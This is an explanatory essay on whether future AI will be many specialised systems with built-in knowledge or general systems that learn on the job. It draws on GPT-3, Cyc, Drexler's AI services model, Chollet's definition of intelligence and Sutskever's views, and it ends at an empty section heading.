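# Will future AI be many specialised systems with built-in knowledge, or general systems that learn by reading?

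## What is the difference between built-in knowledge and learning by reading?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in range, meaning how many kinds of work they can do, and in where their knowledge comes from. A Go-playing program has a narrow range, while a chatbot that drafts contracts, corrects code and translates Danish has a wide one. A system can acquire knowledge during training, or later, by reading a document or practising a job. Two common forecasts address both range and knowledge. Some forecasters expect many task-specific systems, each built for one task or a narrow family of tasks and given the knowledge it needs during training. Others expect a general learner, a system whose main strength is acquiring new knowledge and skills after its developers have finished building it, and which may start out with rather few facts.

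### How a language model works

Most of the systems at issue are language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might follow. To write an answer, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

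Built-in knowledge consists of the facts and skills that training stores in a network's weights. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, developers run the network over an enormous amount of text. At each point, they compare its prediction with the token that actually follows and adjust the weights slightly to make that token more probable. A network predicts the word after "The capital of Peru is" much better if its weights make "Lima" probable, so pretraining stores a great many facts in the weights as a by-product.

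Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen body of data. *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs* (Shankar, 2026), a blog post that estimates how the leading labs train their models, describes three standard stages: pretraining on scraped internet text, a middle stage on high-quality material from particular domains, and a last stage that turns the text predictor into an assistant and trains it to reason and use tools. Labs also now train on more kinds of data. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trained its 2026 model Fable 5 on public web text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models.

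A model's weights normally don't change after release, and a model whose weights are fixed is called a frozen model. It can still use new information from its context, which is the text it is given while it works, such as instructions, earlier conversation or a pasted report. In-context learning is when a model uses examples or information in its context to do something new, with no change to its weights. Retrieval means fetching documents from outside the model and placing them in the context. Acquired knowledge is what a system picks up after training, by reading or by experience.

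### One dosage limit, three routes

The right answer to "What is the most Wegovy a patient can take?" depends on the country, the patient and the date. Wegovy (semaglutide) is an injected weight-loss drug. In the United States, its maximum weekly dose rose from 2.4 to 7.2 milligrams on 19 March 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *FDA greenlights higher-dose GLP-1 obesity shots* (2026). Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, had approved 7.2 milligrams on 6 January. The MHRA's *Medicines regulator approves up to 7.2mg dose of semaglutide (Wegovy)* (2026) restricts the higher dose to adults with a body mass index of 30 or more, whereas the FDA, the American regulator, also allows it for overweight adults with a weight-related condition.

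Pretraining is one way for the number to get into a model. Years of leaflets and articles gave 2.4 milligrams, and each occurrence pushed the weights towards that figure. The figure isn't stored in one place where a pharmacist could correct it when the limit changes. Whether the weights can reflect a change depends on the knowledge cutoff, the date at which the training text ends. *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's reference page for that model, gives a cutoff of January 2026 and a release date of 9 June. At release, the model's weights could hold at most a few weeks of news about the British change and nothing about the American one, which was almost three months old. *GPT-6 Astra*, the equivalent page from OpenAI, gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026, after both changes. But that model's training text presumably contained years of the old American limit and only six weeks of the new one, so it is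 hard to know which figure the model would give without asking it.

The model can also read the number in its context. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) studied what happens when a document differs from what a model has stored in its weights, using 1,294 questions on six subjects, 249 of them about drug doses. In one case, a model answering from memory gave 20 milligrams as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation. The reference text gave 30, and with that text in its context the model answered 30. When the researchers changed the figure in the text to 45, the model answered 45, but when they changed it to 3, 12 or 300, it went back to its own wrong answer of 20.

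A model usually follows a document over its built-in knowledge unless that knowledge makes the document look implausible. When only the document was right, the six models that Wu and colleagues tested followed it 79 to 90% of the time. When the document was wrong and the model's own answer was right, OpenAI's GPT-4o still followed the document in 61% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Opus in 31%. Those models date from 2024, and the rates will have changed, but it is still difficult for a model to tell an error from a genuine update. For example, one of the errors introduced in the experiment was to triple the correct dose of a drug, and the American regulator made the same change to the real dose of Wegovy.

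A person or a system has to give the model the right document, and sometimes the developer does this. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, has quoted the standing instructions that Anthropic places in the context of its model Claude Opus 5. They include a notice about export controls and a suspension that came after the training cutoff, along with a statement that Claude has the information "only from this notice".

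More often, software fetches the text. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. For each question, one network picked out the passages that looked most relevant and another wrote an answer with those passages in its context. The researchers then tested the system with the 2016 and 2018 versions of Wikipedia, without retraining it in between. They asked who held each of 82 political offices, such as the presidency of Peru, that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. The system correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders with the 2016 Wikipedia and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 Wikipedia. With the wrong year's Wikipedia, accuracy fell to 12% or less.

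Lastly, someone can write the new limit into the weights after the model is finished. The obvious method is plain fine-tuning on the new leaflet. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) describes a more careful one. One copy of the model acts as teacher and answers with the retrieved evidence in its context, while another copy sees only the question. Training adjusts only a separate block of memory weights, attached to the second copy, until the two copies' predictions match. This memory still spoils some of the model's previously correct answers, but 21% fewer than one trained to imitate a database lookup. Some models don't offer fine-tuning at all. OpenAI lists it as unsupported for GPT-6 Astra, so a pharmacy chain that uses that model has to supply the new limit through the context or wait for a successor.

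The difference between the routes fits in one line of notation. Let q be the question, d a document, a the answer, W the weights after training and W′ the weights after a later change. Then the model's probability for the answer is

- p(a | q; W) when the fact comes from pretraining,
- p(a | q, d; W) when the model reads it,
- p(a | q; W′) when someone has written it in since.

The last case resembles the first because both end with a fact in the weights. The knowledge counts as acquired if the weights change while the system is in service, based on material it encounters there, but as built in if the developer trains a new model on later text and releases it. Continual learning is the ambitious version of changing the weights in service. It aims for lasting improvement from a stream of new material or experience, without loss of earlier abilities.

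### GPT-3 and the old contrast

Researchers used to sort AI systems on a single scale from narrow to general. AI100's *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?*, a chapter in a 2021 report from a Stanford-based panel, describes narrow systems as excelling at specific tasks and general ones as having the flexibility and adaptability of human intelligence. The panel classed all the leading applications of the time as narrow. By then, OpenAI had already built a system that didn't fit this scale well.

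*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any comparable earlier model. Filtered web pages from 2016 to 2019 made up 60% of its training mix, and the rest came from pages that other sites had linked to, two collections of books, and English Wikipedia. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens in total, but its context could hold only 2,048 tokens at a time, perhaps 1,500 English words.

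Before GPT-3, getting a language model to do a new job generally meant fine-tuning it on thousands of labelled examples. Instead of fine-tuning GPT-3, the researchers put examples in its context, typically 10 to 100 of them, a method they called few-shot learning. For translation, the prompt (the text a user supplies) might contain a list of English sentences with their French versions, then one more English sentence and a blank. The model produces a French translation because that is the most probable continuation of the text.

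Examples in the prompt can change how well a model does on LAMBADA, a test in which it must supply the last word of a passage. Without them, an ordinary text predictor has no way to tell that the passage should end after exactly one word. GPT-3 got 76.2% right with no examples, 72.5% with one fill-in-the-blank example and 86.4% with several. With the same weights, it also did arithmetic, unscrambled words and answered trivia. It matched systems fine-tuned for the purpose on some tests and fell well short on others.

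GPT-3's developers trained it on one task, predicting text, but it could do dozens. The essayist Gwern argued at the time, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, that the real surprise was its ability to pick up tasks from a few examples, which nobody had designed it to do. This made GPT-3 look like a general learner.

GPT-3 had a wide range, but nearly all its knowledge was built in. Its training text was about 146 million times as long as the longest prompt it could take, and it kept nothing from a user's prompt after the session ended. It answered 64.3% of the trivia questions in TriviaQA correctly from its weights alone, with no documents or examples. Brown and colleagues were unsure how much the model learned from examples in the prompt. They thought that using a made-up word after reading one definition probably does involve learning on the spot, but that the ability to translate must come from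 pretraining, and the examples only indicate which stored skill to apply.

### Two questions, four answers

If a system can be wide without acquiring much, range and source of knowledge need separate axes.

| | Knowledge mostly built in | Knowledge mostly acquired |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow range** | AlphaGo | The Wikipedia question-answerer of Lewis and colleagues |
| **Wide range** | GPT-3 | The "cognitive core" (a proposal) |

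AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. Much of its skill came from experience, but it gained that experience during training, so the skill counts as built in. AI100 notes that general methods produced this specialised player.

The Wikipedia system is in the top right because its developers tuned each version for one job, such as answering factual questions, but kept most of the facts outside the model's weights in a replaceable library. The system still used some built-in knowledge. On one set of questions, it answered correctly 11.8% of the time even when no retrieved passage contained the answer, so it must have drawn on its weights.

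The only example in the bottom right is a proposal. The researcher Andrej Karpathy uses the name "cognitive core" for a small model that would keep its problem-solving ability but give up most memorised facts and look them up when needed.

Today's frontier models, the most capable ones available, span the whole bottom row. They can do a very wide range of tasks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the November models designed three working electronic devices, solved two open problems in black-hole physics and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Frontier models hold far more built-in knowledge than a cognitive core would, but they also read. GPT-6 Astra, for example, takes a context of 1,050,000 tokens, about 500 times GPT-3's, and can search the web and a user's files.

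The usual question is whether future AI will be specialised systems with built-in knowledge or general systems that learn. This leaves out specialised systems that learn and general systems with built-in knowledge. It also makes it easy to assume, wrongly, that evidence about how many jobs a system can do settles whether it learns on the job, or vice versa. If a model performs well at a thousand jobs because its developer trained it on all of them before release, that is evidence of wide range but not of learning on the job.

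### What would count as each forecast coming true

The specialised forecast is right about range if, at the date the forecaster names, task-specific systems do more than half of the paid work that AI does. It must also be true that replacing them with the best general model, given the same documents, tools and budget, would make the results clearly worse or more expensive. The threshold of half is arbitrary. A "tax assistant" that consists of a general model and a long prompt should count as a general system, despite its name. The general forecast is right about range if a handful of models, without separate training for each customer's task, do most of that work at least as well as task-specific systems would.

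The test for knowledge needs a job whose facts and methods the model cannot already know, because they postdate its training cutoff or are in private files. The model first takes a closed-book exam, to confirm that it fails. It then gets what a new employee would get, the manuals and some weeks of practice, while the developer changes nothing. If it reaches the standard of a competent worker, keeps the skill after its context is cleared and has not become worse at other things, it has learned the job. If only the next release, trained on that material, is competent, the forecast of built-in knowledge was right.

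AI100 named three marks of more general AI: learning without human-labelled examples, learning continually across many domains without extensive retraining, and carrying skills over to new tasks. Looking up a dose in a leaflet meets only the easiest of these. GPT-3 had the first and much of the third, but none of the second, which the general-learner forecast depends on most.

In the stronger form of that forecast, the system starts with few facts. That would also require a small model that does badly on closed-book questions to match a large, knowledgeable one on real work when both can look things up.

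Two other outcomes are possible. If there were many narrow systems, each reading from its own up-to-date library, the first group of forecasters would be right about range and the second about knowledge. If there were one enormous model that its developer retrained every few months, the reverse would be true.

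## What is the case for many specialised systems?

The case for specialised systems grew out of expert systems, programs of the 1970s and 1980s that applied rules collected from human specialists. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) drew on these programs to propose the knowledge principle, which holds that a program does a complex task well mainly because it has a great deal of specific knowledge about that task. Clever general reasoning contributes much less, and most of the knowledge is far less useful for other tasks.

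### The knowledge principle

Edward Feigenbaum had seen this with Dendral, a program he and colleagues at Stanford wrote to work out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. In one problem, the molecule had 20 carbon atoms, 43 hydrogen atoms and one nitrogen atom, and each body of knowledge the team added reduced the number of candidate structures.

| Knowledge added to Dendral | Candidate structures left |
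|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| How many bonds each kind of atom forms | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for mass spectrometry | 1,284,792 |
| Basic chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for reading magnetic resonance data | 1 |

A computer 43 million times as fast might have managed without built-in knowledge of chemistry. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought such a machine might exist by 1995, but in 1965 a programmer could already get that knowledge by asking a chemist.

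Many useful jobs were also narrow enough for this to be practical. With 50 to 1,000 if-then rules, a program could match an ordinary practitioner, and with about twice as many it could get most of the way to expert level. By 1987 there were thousands of expert systems, in fields from geology to machine repair, and they had little in common except that they relied on rules of thumb.

But Lenat and Feigenbaum didn't think separate task-specific systems were enough. Expert systems failed badly on problems just outside their subject. A program for diagnosing skin diseases might diagnose measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots. Engineers also couldn't simply connect hundreds of these systems, because each represented the world in its own simplified way. If someone accidentally drills a hole through the base plate of a milling machine, a person can see that the machine can still handle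 large parts but that small ones might fall through. A factory scheduling program that represents the machine at only one level of detail can't work this out. Lenat and Feigenbaum concluded that specialised systems would need a shared layer of common knowledge, which they estimated at roughly a million entries.

They also thought a system has to know a lot before it can learn much by reading. Lenat had written two programs, AM and Eurisko, that searched for new ideas on their own. AM started with about 100 simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred rules of thumb, and it produced hundreds of surprising results before it stopped finding new ones. Lenat blamed the small amount of knowledge it started with. So they planned three stages. First, people would write in common knowledge by hand. Then the system would know enough to learn faster by reading, and finally it would do its own research.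 Lenat and Feigenbaum mocked researchers' hopes for a shortcut, such as "If only our neural net were big enough."

### Cyc

Lenat had begun the first stage in 1984 with a project called Cyc. Its staff went through encyclopedia articles sentence by sentence and wrote down what each author had assumed the reader already knew. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, give the example of a horse that someone leads into a barn "while its head was still wet". Readers know the head is the horse's because barns don't have heads. Staff would generalise the fact as far as they could, in this case to "animals have heads", and enter it in formal logic. Other entries state that people have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, whereas half a table isn't a table (Lenat, 1995).

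Cyc also had to draw conclusions from these statements. It had a general theorem prover, a program that could in principle derive whatever followed from them but was extremely slow. The engineers therefore added specialised reasoners, such as one for questions about what is located inside what and another for quadratic equations. Lenat and Marcus report that Cyc had 20 of these by 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. Lenat eventually noticed that over a million queries in a row had reached the general prover and timed out. The team switched the prover off, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster. In Cyc, specialised methods clearly outperformed a general reasoner, though this doesn't show that they would outperform a general learner.

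The project as a whole went much less well. In 1987, Lenat and Feigenbaum expected a useful knowledge base to take about 200 person-years, $50 million and a decade. In *Cyc*, a 2025 obituary for the project, Liu counts 2,000 person-years, $200 million and 40 years, which produced 30 million rules but no evidence of general intelligence. Cyc never reached the second stage, when it would learn faster by reading than its staff could type.

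Cyc found some customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that its commercial partner worked with the Cleveland Clinic on finding patients for clinical studies, which required adding new medical information to the knowledge base. Few researchers outside the company adopted Cyc. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that this may be because the system was closed. But that can't explain why Cyc didn't learn to read for itself.

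Cyc's failure is evidence against writing knowledge in by hand. It is weaker evidence on whether competence needs a lot of knowledge, and language models suggest that it does. A person reading day and night at 250 words a minute would take about 1,700 years to finish GPT-3's training text. Lenat was right that a system that starts with no knowledge learns slowly, but computers eventually became fast enough for slow learning to work. Big neural nets, which he and Feigenbaum had mocked, then acquired the kind of knowledge that the two had assigned people to type in. Once trained, such a model can learn a new word from a single definition, much as the second stage of their plan required.

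Lenat never accepted that this made Cyc obsolete. In 2023, Lenat and Marcus argued that language models give plausible answers without reliable reasoning, and proposed combining them with systems like Cyc so that each could check the other. A language model's claim would be suspect if no logical argument supported it, as would a conclusion from Cyc if nothing like it appeared in human writing.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on content and architecture

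In a long series of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how machine intelligence would develop. They disagreed about Cyc, among other things.

Hanson defended Lenat's view that architecture (the basic design of a system) is overrated, and that the AI systems of the time learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. His reasons came largely from economics. Most innovation consists of many small improvements, each useful in a limited area, while big general insights are rare and account for only a small part of growth. If intelligence is similar, a capable AI is mostly a huge stock of content, meaning facts, methods and tools. No team could produce all of that alone, so teams that shared or traded content would outpace a team that kept to itself. Many systems would then improve together, with no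 single one far ahead.

Yudkowsky thought that a few insights into architecture mattered most, and pointed to human evolution. Human brains are three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same general layout, and the two lineages separated only several million years ago. That isn't long for evolution to build a large collection of separate mental tools. Yet only humans have science, so a few changes to the design seem to have made an enormous difference.

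Yudkowsky had explained the objection to Cyc a year earlier, with a parable about people who can add but don't know how they do it. Their engineers build an adding machine by typing in facts one at a time, such as "seven plus six is thirteen". Experts then disagree about how many millions of facts a machine needs before it can add in general, and some propose that it should learn the rest by reading. They lack the short procedure that generates all the facts. Yudkowsky also doubted that AI systems would trade content. A chess program might use a database of past games, but AI projects didn't buy one another's finished knowledge and add it to their own systems.

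The parable works for addition because a short procedure generates every sum. A system can't work out the maximum dose of Wegovy or the name of Peru's president that way, so if it needs such facts, it has to get them from somewhere. The evolutionary argument is better, but humans also have language, so each generation inherits content that chimpanzees never accumulate. Some of the difference between the species that Yudkowsky attributed to brain design may come from that content, which would support Hanson.

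Language models match part of what Yudkowsky and Hanson each predicted. Their architecture is fairly simple, and developers use much the same design for translation, programming and trivia, as Yudkowsky's view would suggest. The models also needed an immense amount of content written by millions of people, which fits Hanson's view. But Hanson's conclusion that there would be many systems also depended on the premise that no one project could gather most of the content. A single training run on a large part of the internet puts a great deal of it into one system.

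### Drexler's AI services model

K. Eric Drexler gave a different reason to expect many systems, based on how developers build AI. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes an AI services model, in which advanced AI is a growing collection of task-focused services, including services that build new ones. A service is a task done for a client, who may be a person or another program. Drexler argued for this model over the common picture of advanced AI as one agent (roughly, a system that plans and acts in the world to reach goals) that keeps improving itself until it outperforms people at everything.

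The model of many specialised systems starts from a distinction between learning and competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly, even though the child can't yet do much, and call an expert intelligent for what the expert can already do. An expert who took a drug that blocked new long-term memories could still solve hard problems. Learning and competence normally go together in humans, but AI developers routinely separate them. They train a system, release it as a fixed product, and copy its skills to a million machines by download. They can also pool what those machines encounter and use it to train the next version.

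If that is right, customers may not use general learners even if learning algorithms become very powerful. Developers could keep the learning in their laboratories and release only its results. This is a forecast of built-in knowledge in the sense used here, and it is compatible with very fast progress.

Drexler's account of that progress assumes that AI will gradually automate all human tasks, including those that make up AI research. In 2017, programs could already search for better network designs and training settings, though people still had to define what the programs searched through. As more of the research becomes automatic, AI improves faster, without any one system having to rewrite itself.

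A new service, such as a translator, would come about roughly as follows. A client describes a need, and one service interprets the request and asks for clarification. Others propose designs, combine existing components, train the result on data for the task and test it. After release, the developer collects feedback and eventually issues an upgrade. The translator contains no machinery for building AI, and the system that built it doesn't need to be able to translate.

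Drexler explains how a collection of services could be general by imagining a map of all possible tasks, with similar tasks close together. Each service covers an area of the map. Software represents a new request as a long list of numbers that gives its position on the map, then looks for the nearest service. One algorithm that Drexler cites for this kind of search takes milliseconds to find 100 near neighbours among more than 10 million items. If no service covers the request, the software passes it to a slower one that trains a new model for tasks of that kind. If that fails too, the request goes to research services that look for new designs and training methods. The first customer for an unusual task would wait longer and pay more, but later customers could use the new service.

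### Would a general agent add anything?

Drexler thought a single agent that could do everything would add very little. People value AI for particular results, such as a proof, a spacecraft design or care for a patient, and none of these needs every skill at once. Developers who could build a self-improving agent would already have tools that can build AI systems, and would naturally use them to make products. A single agent that did everything would also need all the abilities of the specialised systems, plus whatever it takes to combine them. Drexler still expected someone to build such an agent unless others actively prevented it, because so many people want it built.

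Part of this argument is true by definition. Drexler calls his model "comprehensive AI services", and a comprehensive collection includes any service that anyone could want, including one that coordinates all the others behind a single interface. Drexler says that anyone who thinks an agent could offer more has either misunderstood the model or rejects it, for example as infeasible. That is fair, but it leaves open whether developers would reach comprehensive services by building many parts and combining them, or by training one broad system and applying it to each task. Drexler favoured separate parts because AI at the time was built that way. Different networks recognised faces, played Go and translated French, and he thought it would be surprising if one architecture turned out to be best for all three.

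The services in this model can know a great deal. Translation is Drexler's main example, because a good translator of a chemistry textbook needs to know chemistry, and a good translator of novels needs to understand people. A system could know more about the world than any human and still only translate text. Google had already trained a single network on 12 language pairs, with no more parameters than its model for one pair, and its quality came reasonably close to that of the best single-pair models. Drexler drew conclusions about safety from the translation example, but it also means that a developer can increase how much a system knows without increasing how many jobs it does.

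Drexler had presented these ideas in London the year before, in a talk with the same title as the report, *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2018). Afterwards, someone asked whether a system that combined general learning with competence at everything wouldn't be more useful than a system with only one of the two. Drexler replied that general learning algorithms were very plausible, but that training one system on everything in the world with one objective was not "a coherent idea". If a developer wants a system to get better at organic chemistry, ancient Greek and controlling a tennis-playing robot, what should the reward be? Drexler thought these were simply many tasks, and that it made sense to treat them as many services.

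OpenAI answered much of that question a month after Drexler's report came out, when it published GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. GPT-2 was trained to predict the next token. A system that knows some organic chemistry is better at predicting text about organic chemistry, and the same is true of ancient Greek, so a single objective rewards learning both. The tennis robot is a harder case, since text contains little about how to move a motor. Drexler had come close to this idea in the same talk, when he proposed training predictive models on what people write so that AI systems could anticipate what people would object to. But he presented such a model as one more useful component.

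### If one algorithm could learn everything

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised Drexler's report when it appeared, considered the services model more likely than any single alternative because it extends existing trends, while most of the others need something new. Copying a human brain into software, for example, would require a complete map of the brain, and researchers hadn't managed that even for a tiny worm. But Shah didn't think the services model was more likely than all the alternatives combined.

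One alternative was that somebody would find a single, very efficient algorithm that could learn anything. A reader objected that this needn't change much. Developers could put the algorithm inside every existing service. A translation service that used it would still be a translation service, and being able to learn anything wouldn't give it goals of its own.

Shah mostly agreed, but thought the discovery would change what people built. In Drexler's account, services come first and capture most of the economic benefits, so an agent that arrives later adds little. If the algorithm comes first, those benefits are still available, and Shah predicted that someone would build a general agent to get them. The claim that general agents add little value therefore holds only if services already do most of the work by the time a general learner becomes feasible.

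A weaker version of the reader's point still holds, because a company with the efficient algorithm could sell separate products for law, medicine and accounting, for convenience or to keep each one focused. But it would no longer need to develop each one separately, and that need was Drexler's main reason for expecting the systems themselves to be different.

Later developments matched neither case very well. Shah had expected services to surpass people through specialisation, size and experience pooled from many users, while people might still learn from fewer examples. Language models are large and learn from pooled text, and they do need far more examples than people, so by that standard nobody had found the efficient algorithm. GPT-3 was still broad, because its developers trained an inefficient learner on an enormous amount of text. General systems could therefore compete with the specialised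 services in Drexler's model well before anyone had found an efficient learning algorithm.

### How Drexler's report compares with later models

In 2023, after the release of GPT-4, Drexler compared the report with what had happened. He judged that, overall, the abstract model fitted rather well, even though the technology was nothing like what he had anticipated.

Drexler's distinction between learning and competence has held up best. Frozen models do skilled work for months without learning anything lasting. He was also right that a system with very broad knowledge can still do a bounded job, such as summarising documents, though he admitted that the methods for keeping language models to a task were flawed. AI has also contributed to AI development piece by piece, as he predicted. An early example was using language models to write training data for other models, which Anthropic still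 did for Fable 5.

Drexler wrongly expected specialised services to come from specialised systems. Instead, one general technology could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He had also argued that a single general system would be harder to build than a collection of parts. In 2023 he accepted that language models had weakened this argument considerably, though not decisively. General agents looked easier to build than he had thought, and he expected people to build them. But he still knew of no persuasive argument that they would be more valuable or safer than a well-organised group of task-focused agents.

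Drexler replied that general ability makes specialisation easier. A developer can build a contract-review service by adapting a general model with fine-tuning or a carefully written prompt, and the result may be cheaper and more reliable than the general model alone. This is a good point, but it gives up much of the forecast about range. Drexler defined services by what they do and deliberately left open how developers would build them, so a thousand services that all run on one model with different prompts would fit his picture. But each of them, like the "tax assistant" mentioned earlier, would count as a general system, so they would be evidence for the other side. Services with their own fine-tuned models would still count for Drexler if they clearly beat the general model on quality or cost.

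## What is the case for a general system that learns each job?

The British mathematician Turing (1950) estimated how long it would take to write an adult mind by hand, as a program that could hold a typed conversation well enough for a questioner to mistake it for a person. He doubted that this needed more than a billion binary digits, about half of what the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* contained. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people could finish in fifty years if they never threw anything away. "Some more expeditious method seems desirable," he wrote, and proposed programming a child's mind and educating it.

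An argument for a general learner can show that such a system is possible, that it would be more useful than one with built-in knowledge, or that developers will build it first. Most well-known arguments show one of these at best.

### Turing's child machine

Turing compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". If that is right, programmers only have to write the mechanism, and teaching fills in the rest in roughly the time it takes to educate a child. Nobody would get the mechanism right at the first attempt, so experimenters would build one child machine, see how well it learned, change something and try again. Evolution works in a similar way, but Turing hoped to go faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a remedy.

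Reward and punishment could only be part of the teaching. Each signal carries very little information, so a pupil taught only this way learns very slowly. A child who had to discover the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before finishing it. Turing therefore wanted the machine to understand a language, so that a teacher could tell it things. It could then learn from instructions, much as a new employee learns from a manual.

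Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views. He had taught one child machine a few things, but his methods were too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. Human children are better evidence that general learners are possible, since every competent adult was once a child who knew almost nothing. Turing's estimate that writing down what an adult knows would take sixty people fifty years also suggests that teaching a machine is quicker, and the 2,000 person-years that went into Cyc support this. But none of this shows that a machine has to keep learning once it starts work. Developers of language models took half of Turing's advice. They start with a network that knows nothing and train it on a vast amount of text, but they stop teaching it before they put it to work.

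### Ngo on jobs with too little training data

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, gave a reason in 2020 to expect general systems to come first, at least for some jobs. In his "task-based approach", developers optimise a system for each task. In his "generalisation-based approach", a system reuses what it learned elsewhere to do new tasks with little or no training on them. Ngo compared the task-based approach to electricity, a powerful and general technology that people still had to adapt to each use. His examples of generalisation were GPT-2, GPT-3 and humans. Evolution and childhood train people on tasks quite unlike their adult jobs, but people reuse the same skills to do those jobs.

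Ngo doubted that the task-based approach would get as far as Drexler expected, but he thought it would do well wherever there was plenty of data. It would produce superhuman self-driving cars first, and might then automate most of the tasks in medicine, law and mathematics. Running a company seemed much harder to train for. A chief executive sets strategy, hires people and writes speeches, and each decision depends on the industry, the company's culture, its competitors, its government and how all of these will change over decades. Ngo thought this virtually impossible to simulate. There are also too few real chief executives to supply the data, since reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, guided by a score) often takes billions of steps even for much simpler tasks. An enormous effort might eventually succeed, but he expected that long before then developers would have trained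 systems on tasks with plenty of data, such as following instructions in a simulated world, and that the skills would carry over to running a company.

This is an argument about what developers will build first, and GPT-3's range supports it. It is less relevant to where a system's knowledge comes from. A model with frozen weights that reads a company's files and advises its board is generalising, but it may learn nothing that lasts. Ngo also saw the two approaches as a spectrum, because people can divide up tasks however they like. For example, AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, practised against itself and then had to beat opponents with other styles, which could count as the same task or a new one.

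Most published comments on Ngo's report concern its other claims, but one critic raised two relevant points. The first was that training may become less of an obstacle as people get better at designing simulated environments, so developers might be able to train a chief executive directly after all. Ngo also expected many copies of a general system to divide up large jobs between them. The critic thought the system might instead give parts of itself to smaller systems with dedicated tasks, since not every subtask needs the whole system. In that case developers would build the general system first, but specialised systems would still do much of the work.

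### Chollet's definition of intelligence

It is hard to tell whether a system has generalised without knowing how much it had already practised. In 2019, François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, built this into a definition: intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form,

- intelligence shown on a task = generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

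Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system has practised. Priors are the relevant knowledge it started with, and experience is the practice it has had. Chollet's full formula averages this over a range of tasks and gives more weight to the more valuable ones.

Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 50 hands and the other after 50 million. If they started with the same knowledge, the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition, even though they play equally well. A developer can get a high score by adding practice data until the test contains almost nothing new. In the extreme case, a program that looks up every answer in a table gets full marks without generalising at all. Chollet designed a set of puzzles, called ARC, to make this kind of preparation difficult. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the test-taker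 must work out from a few examples.

The definition gives a good reason not to treat high scores as proof that a system learns well. But a definition can't show that a general learner is possible or will come first, and this one doesn't show that it would be more useful. Someone who wants a tax return filed has no reason to care whether the software trained on five examples or five million. Efficient learning is useful when examples are scarce or expensive, or when the job keeps changing.

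### Sutskever's fifteen-year-old

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later started Safe Superintelligence, described two students of competitive programming in a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises all the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does really well. Patel and Sutskever agreed that the second student would have the better career. Sutskever thought AI models were like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem in existence and then generate more.

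This might explain why the models of the time did so well on hard tests but made silly mistakes. When asked to fix a bug, a model might introduce a second one, then fix that one by bringing back the first. AI companies had teams that built reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring. Sutskever suspected that these teams took their ideas from the tests they wanted the next model to do well on.

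He also thought the field had the wrong goal. The term artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do everything a person can, caught on as a reaction to programs that could only play chess. Pretraining then made models better at nearly everything at once. Together, the term and the technique suggested a finished product that already knows every job. By that standard, Sutskever said, "a human being is not an AGI", because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning instead. He would aim for something like a superintelligent fifteen-year-old, a great student who doesn't know very much. It would then learn to be a programmer or a doctor, and deploying it would include a period of trial and error.

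Sutskever argued that a general system could learn each job because people can. One objection is that evolution gave people a head start, and he accepted this for sight and movement. For example, a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but Sutskever thought he could already recognise cars well enough to drive when he was five. Mathematics and programming, however, are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them specifically, and people still learn them quickly and reliably. He took this as a sign that people simply have a better method of learning.

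But evolution may have supplied general abilities that happen to be useful in mathematics and programming, as Ngo's account of human skills suggests.

This argument also can't show that anyone will build such a learner soon. Sutskever said he had opinions about the underlying principle but that circumstances made it hard to discuss them. He added that the problem may be harder than it looks if human neurons compute more than people think.

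Patel suggested that such a learner would be very useful because many copies of it could take different jobs, and the developer could then combine what they had learned, which people can't do with their minds. The combined system would be able to do every job in the economy, even if it never improved its own design. Drexler had also imagined pooling the experience of many machines, but in his model the developer uses it to train the next version. Learning on the job is more useful than this only if the next version comes too late or leaves out something that a particular customer's copy needs to know.

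### Sutton and Javed's big world

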